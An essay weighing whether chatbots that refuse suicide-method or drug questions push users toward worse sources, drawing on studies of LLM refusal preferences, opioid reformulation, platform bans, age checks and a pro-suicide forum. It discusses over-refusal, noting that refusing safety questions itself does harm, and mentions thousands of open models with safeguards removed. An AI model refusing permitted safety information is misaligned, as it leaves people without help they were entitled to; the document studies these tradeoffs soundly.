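Withholding a suicide method protects people only if some of them stop looking, or find nothing worse than the answer they wanted. Some critics of strict chatbots argue that people who are refused will turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, or to a forum where strangers encourage suicide, and end up in more danger. Researchers call this displacement and have measured it for painkillers, pornography and banned online communities, but hardly anyone has looked for it among chatbot users.

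### What would have to be true

For displacement to make a refusal worse than an answer, some users must keep looking after the refusal, and they must be able to reach a worse source. That source must also add enough danger to outweigh the benefit to everyone who gives up. Suppose a share *m* of refused users move to the worse source. Call the risk of death *w* for them, *s* for those who stop looking, and *a* for people who get an answer. Refusing then does more harm than answering if:

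*m* × *w* + (1 − *m*) × *s* > *a*

As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 people ask for a suicide method, and 20 of them would die if they all got a detailed answer, 10 if they all stopped looking, and 40 if they all went to a pro-suicide forum. Refusing would then save lives only if fewer than a third of them went to the forum. If the forum would lead to 25 deaths instead of 40, refusing would save lives as long as fewer than two-thirds went. The example shows that a few refused users turning to a worse source is not enough to justify answering.

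Refusing a safety question, by contrast, does harm even if the user doesn't go anywhere else. A correct warning about alcohol and sedatives makes the sleepless drinker safer than no reply would, so *a* is lower than *s*. Whether refused users turn to worse sources therefore matters most when the answer itself is dangerous.

The formula also compares a refusal only with a full answer. Fewer users may turn to other sources if a chatbot withholds the method but keeps talking than if it ends the conversation, but nobody has measured that either. For chatbots, *m* and *w* are both unknown, and no published study appears to have tracked what real users turned to after a refusal.

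### What chatbot research shows

The most direct evidence is a model of user choice. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how much users want to make risky requests and which language model gives them the best reply when some may refuse. Proprietary models gave better replies and had larger market shares, but refused more often. According to the user-choice model, those refusals let weaker open-source models compete for the risky requests.

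As a simplified, invented example, suppose a good answer is worth 2 points to a user if it comes from a proprietary model and 1 if it comes from an open model, and a refusal is worth 0. In a standard choice model, each option's share is proportional to *e* raised to its expected value. If neither model refuses, the proprietary one gets 73% of users. If it refuses 60% of risky requests and the open model refuses 10%, their expected values are 0.8 and 0.9, and the proprietary model's share of those requests falls to 48%.

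The estimates support the idea that refusals can push people toward other models, but they don't show anyone switching. Voters on LMArena see both replies side by side, so a person refused by one model already has the other's answer on the screen and doesn't have to decide whether to keep looking. The label "risky" also covers far more than suicide and drugs, and a weaker model isn't necessarily more dangerous.

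Kireyev and Vitorino also found that making every model follow the same moderation policy could move users back to the proprietary models. A uniform policy would remove one reason to switch, but it would be hard to enforce on models that people can download and alter. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed, and 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models. Those totals measure how many models and applications exist, but a published model may have few users or none.

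Many chatbot users can easily switch to another chatbot. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly through technology forums and professional networks. Among the 170 who gave complete answers about the products they used, 82% had used at least two chatbots in the past six months and 53% at least three. Asked about their biggest frustration, 15% of those who answered named censorship or excessive refusals, the second most common complaint after made-up facts. The 26 Grok users in the survey rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it.

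The survey didn't ask what people did after a particular refusal, and its examples of censorship included blocked creative writing. A suicidal person who switched to Grok to escape referrals also wouldn't necessarily find it more permissive. In Nepal and colleagues' test, Grok 4.7 kept urging outside help in almost every reply to a user who had declined it.

Models without safeguards are a less convenient alternative. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied an online community of people who run open models themselves. Some members resented the "paternalistic" filters of proprietary products and valued being able to set their own safety standards. But members also complained that open models were hard to install and generally less capable. Enthusiasts will put up with that, but a person in crisis probably won't start installing software. A ready-made application would remove much of the difficulty.

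### Where people in crisis went next

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to describing what people do after a chatbot conversation ends. The researchers asked 53 American adults to write about the most memorable time they had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. After the conversation, 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend or relative, and 16% went to sleep.

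None of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot repeatedly recommended one. One person grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline," and then went to sleep, but didn't report turning to a worse source. The study describes nobody moving to a forum or a less careful chatbot, though about a quarter of the respondents fall outside its main outcome categories.

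The respondents also rated friends and family as more available, and more likely choices in a crisis, than social media, online forums or other technology. This is weak evidence that some people would turn to someone they know if a chatbot refused them. However, a third had chosen the chatbot because they feared other people would judge them, about a third had no professional or friend available at the time, and a quarter didn't want to be a burden. If a chatbot refuses to help these people, they may well turn to nobody.

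The sample can't show how often refused users turn to worse sources. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through a mental health charity, and 79% of the 53 respondents were satisfied with the conversation they described. People who went to a pro-suicide forum after a refusal would be unlikely to choose that experience to describe, and those who died could not take part. Only four respondents said they had been actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot.

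Sam Nelson's case shows why researchers would need to follow people beyond the day of a refusal. He closed the tab when ChatGPT refused his question about kratom, but within two years he was getting dosing information from ChatGPT itself. A study that recorded only the next website he visited would have missed his most important source.

Researchers could measure how often refused users turn to worse sources by recruiting volunteers to share their browsing and chatbot histories. If 2% of people visited a dangerous site after one refusal style and 1% did after another, a trial would need about 2,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Based on OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, a panel of 100,000 users might include 150 with signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Even if these were different people every week and all got a refusal, filling both groups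 would take about seven months. The researchers would also need a way to help anyone they saw in danger, and that help would change the behavior they were trying to measure.

### When opioids became harder to get

The strongest evidence for displacement comes from drug policy. In August 2010, the maker of OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, replaced it with a version that was harder to misuse. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) compared American states with different rates of OxyContin misuse before the change. Misuse fell most in the states where it had been most common, and heroin deaths then rose most in the same states. For each percentage-point drop in misuse, there were about 3 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. The new pill could explain up to 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths that followed.

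Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) found that heroin deaths rose faster where heroin had already been easier to get, as the displacement claim would predict. By their estimate, a heroin death replaced each death that the new pill prevented, so the change didn't reduce total deaths, but this doesn't mean it increased them. The change may also have spread hepatitis C, because heroin users often inject. Powell, Alpert and Pacula (2019) reported that hepatitis C infections rose by 222% in states with above-average OxyContin misuse and by 75% in the others.

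Patients can also lose their supply when a doctor stops prescribing. Oliva and colleagues (2020) studied about 1.4 million American veterans who had received opioids, and compared the risk of death from overdose or suicide before and after treatment stopped. Stopping was associated with 1.67 times the risk for people treated for 30 days or less, and 6.77 times the risk for people treated for more than 400 days. Agnoli and colleagues (2021) found that 113,618 patients on stable high doses had more than twice as many mental health crises after their doctors began reducing the dose (7.6 per 100 person-years, compared with 3.3).

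Doctors often stop or reduce opioids because a patient is already in trouble, so these figures probably exaggerate the effect. They also don't show that the patients went to a worse source, since untreated pain and withdrawal are dangerous in themselves. Some evidence that patients do turn to worse sources comes from Coffin and colleagues (2020), who found that patients in San Francisco used heroin and other people's painkillers more often after their own prescriptions ended.

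Having a single question refused is very different from being cut off from opioids. Someone dependent on opioids becomes ill within a day or so without them and has a powerful reason to take whatever is available, but a chatbot's refusal to describe a suicide method doesn't cause withdrawal. The comparison fits better when a person has relied on a chatbot every night for months and it suddenly stops discussing what troubles them. Among the veterans, stopping was most dangerous for those who had been treated longest, which is at least a reason to study long-term chatbot users separately.

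### Respelled tags and age checks

Displacement is much easier online, where people may find an alternative in seconds. Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied what happened after Instagram blocked searches for some tags used to promote eating disorders and put warnings on others. In 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, users got around the restrictions by respelling the tags, and the spellings grew more elaborate over time. Communities that used the new spellings had 15–30% more participation and support, and their posts focused more on self-harm.

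This closely resembles a user rewording a refused question, and the worse source was on the same platform. But the researchers counted posts and did not measure illness. The restrictions may have kept away many mildly curious people and left only the most committed, whose posts would look more extreme even if nobody had become more ill. Those people were also looking for one another, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question may need only one reply.

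The clearest figures on how quickly people switch sources come from laws that require pornography sites to check users' ages. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, compared Google searches in American states that had passed such laws with a weighted mix of states that had not. Three months after a law passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply had risen by 48.1%, and searches for VPN services, which can hide a user's location, had risen by 23.6%. The result held up across many variations of the analysis.

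The two percentages have different starting points, so they don't show that nearly everyone who left the first site went to the second. If both sites began with 100 searches, the first lost 51 and the second gained 48. If the second began with only 50, it gained 24, less than half of what the first lost. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, an earlier version of the study, that Google also reports searches on a relative scale. They think overall consumption probably fell.

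Britain's experience has been similar since age checks became mandatory in July 2025. Visits to popular pornography sites dropped sharply and VPN use rose, according to The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks*. Biometric Update's *Is age verification killing porn site traffic?* reports data from Ofcom, the British media regulator, suggesting that about a third of users gave up rather than prove their age. In a poll described in the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* (2026), 45% of 1,397 pornography users had visited sites that didn't comply. Some had probably used those sites before the law changed, but Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) says some sites are gaining users because they don't check ages.

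A modest obstacle led many people to give up and many others to switch sites. Most of them were not in distress, though, and could still have used the original site by proving their age. They also knew of a close substitute. People looking up a drug dose can often find it on a web page, but a web page can't replace a chatbot's sympathy.

### When a platform bans a community

Bans on online communities offer some evidence against displacement. In 2015, Reddit closed several forums for harassment. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) followed the members of two of them, one devoted to mocking fat people and the other to racism. More of these users than expected stopped using their accounts. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech, and the forums they moved to on Reddit didn't become more hateful.

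The study couldn't follow people who left for other websites, so Reddit may have solved its own problem partly by moving it to those sites. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) examined that possibility in two other communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. One was made up of Donald Trump supporters and the other of "incels," men who resent their lack of sexual relationships. Both became much less active after the move and attracted fewer newcomers. The Trump supporters' posts also became more hostile and showed more signs of radicalization, but the incels' posts showed no clear change of that kind.

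These communities depended on having many members in one place, and a ban scattered them. A person alone with a chatbot has no such audience to lose and can go elsewhere without persuading anyone to follow, so the bans probably understate how easily a refused user could move. Hate speech is also not a response to an urgent personal need, though some of the incels may have been in considerable distress.

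The Trump supporters' move also suggests that counting how many people leave can mislead, because the count doesn't measure the risk to those people. Suppose a refusal leads 95 of 100 users to stop looking, and the other five go to a place that encourages suicide. The refusal would appear very successful, but if those five were the ones in most danger, it might have saved few lives.

### Forums that encourage suicide

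Pro-suicide forums are the strongest reason to worry that refused users turn to worse sources. The Star's *UK fines online suicide forum linked to 130 deaths* (2026) reports that Ofcom fined the US-based host of one forum £950,000 in May 2026 over content that encouraged and assisted suicide. Molly Rose Foundation's *Ofcom fines online suicide forum £950,000 after campaign by survivors* links the same forum to at least 164 deaths in the UK.

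Neither figure shows how many people would have lived if the forum had not existed. Its visitors were often suicidal before they found it, so some would have died anyway. The true number of deaths linked to it may be higher, because investigators don't always learn which websites a person used. About 7,000 people die by suicide in the UK each year, so even 164 deaths are a small fraction of UK suicides over the forum's lifetime. But only a small fraction of suicidal people visit the forum, so the danger to each visitor could still be very high.

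It is unknown how many of these people had first asked a chatbot and been refused. The forum is older than ChatGPT, so its earliest visitors can't have done so. The forum could still be more dangerous than a single answer because it offers company and encouragement as well as information, and a lonely person may find the company hardest to leave. Even the moderated forum that Spahn and colleagues reviewed left some suicidal people feeling worse.

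A regulator can make such a forum harder to reach. Ofcom found that the provider's early attempts to block British visitors were ineffective and inconsistently applied. By July 2026 the block was stopping most UK users, according to *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits* (Figueiredo, 2026). Ofcom therefore had no basis for asking a court to make internet providers block the site, and campaigners condemned its decision to take no further action. A partial block leaves some people at risk, but it makes a chatbot's refusal safer because fewer refused users can reach the forum. The risk that refused users will turn to the forum is therefore at least as good a reason to act against the forum as to loosen the chatbot's rules.

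### Which comparison fits a person at a keyboard?

The answer depends on what people want and how badly they want it. People who ask about a drug they are going to take tonight most resemble the pornography users. Many other sources offer what they want and are easy to reach, so a refusal will probably send many of them elsewhere. That isn't always bad, because a harm reduction service's website may be more accurate than the chatbot, particularly on doses. If the chatbot recommends that website when it withholds the dose, they may end up with a better source. If it only declines, they may find a forum where people boast about how much they took.

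Someone in a brief suicidal crisis probably resembles the people who gave up when a site asked for identification, and those whom smaller packs of painkillers may have protected. They have no drug dependence driving them to continue, and an hour's delay may be enough. Withholding a method is most likely to work for this group. Someone who has been planning for weeks is more like the Instagram users who kept finding new spellings. A refusal may not stop that person, but a detailed answer would not make them safer either, and they may have told no one except the chatbot.

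The chatbot should refuse to give either of them a method but keep talking with them. Anthropic's advice to tell users what Claude won't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, is sensible for a question about tax or a request for a violent scene in a novel. When someone asks how to die, "elsewhere" may be a pro-suicide forum, so the reply should give them a reason to continue the conversation, or a particular person to contact. If the user mentions reading such a forum, the chatbot can ask what they get from it. If they answer "they're the only ones who understand", they need other people to talk to more than they need another warning about the site.
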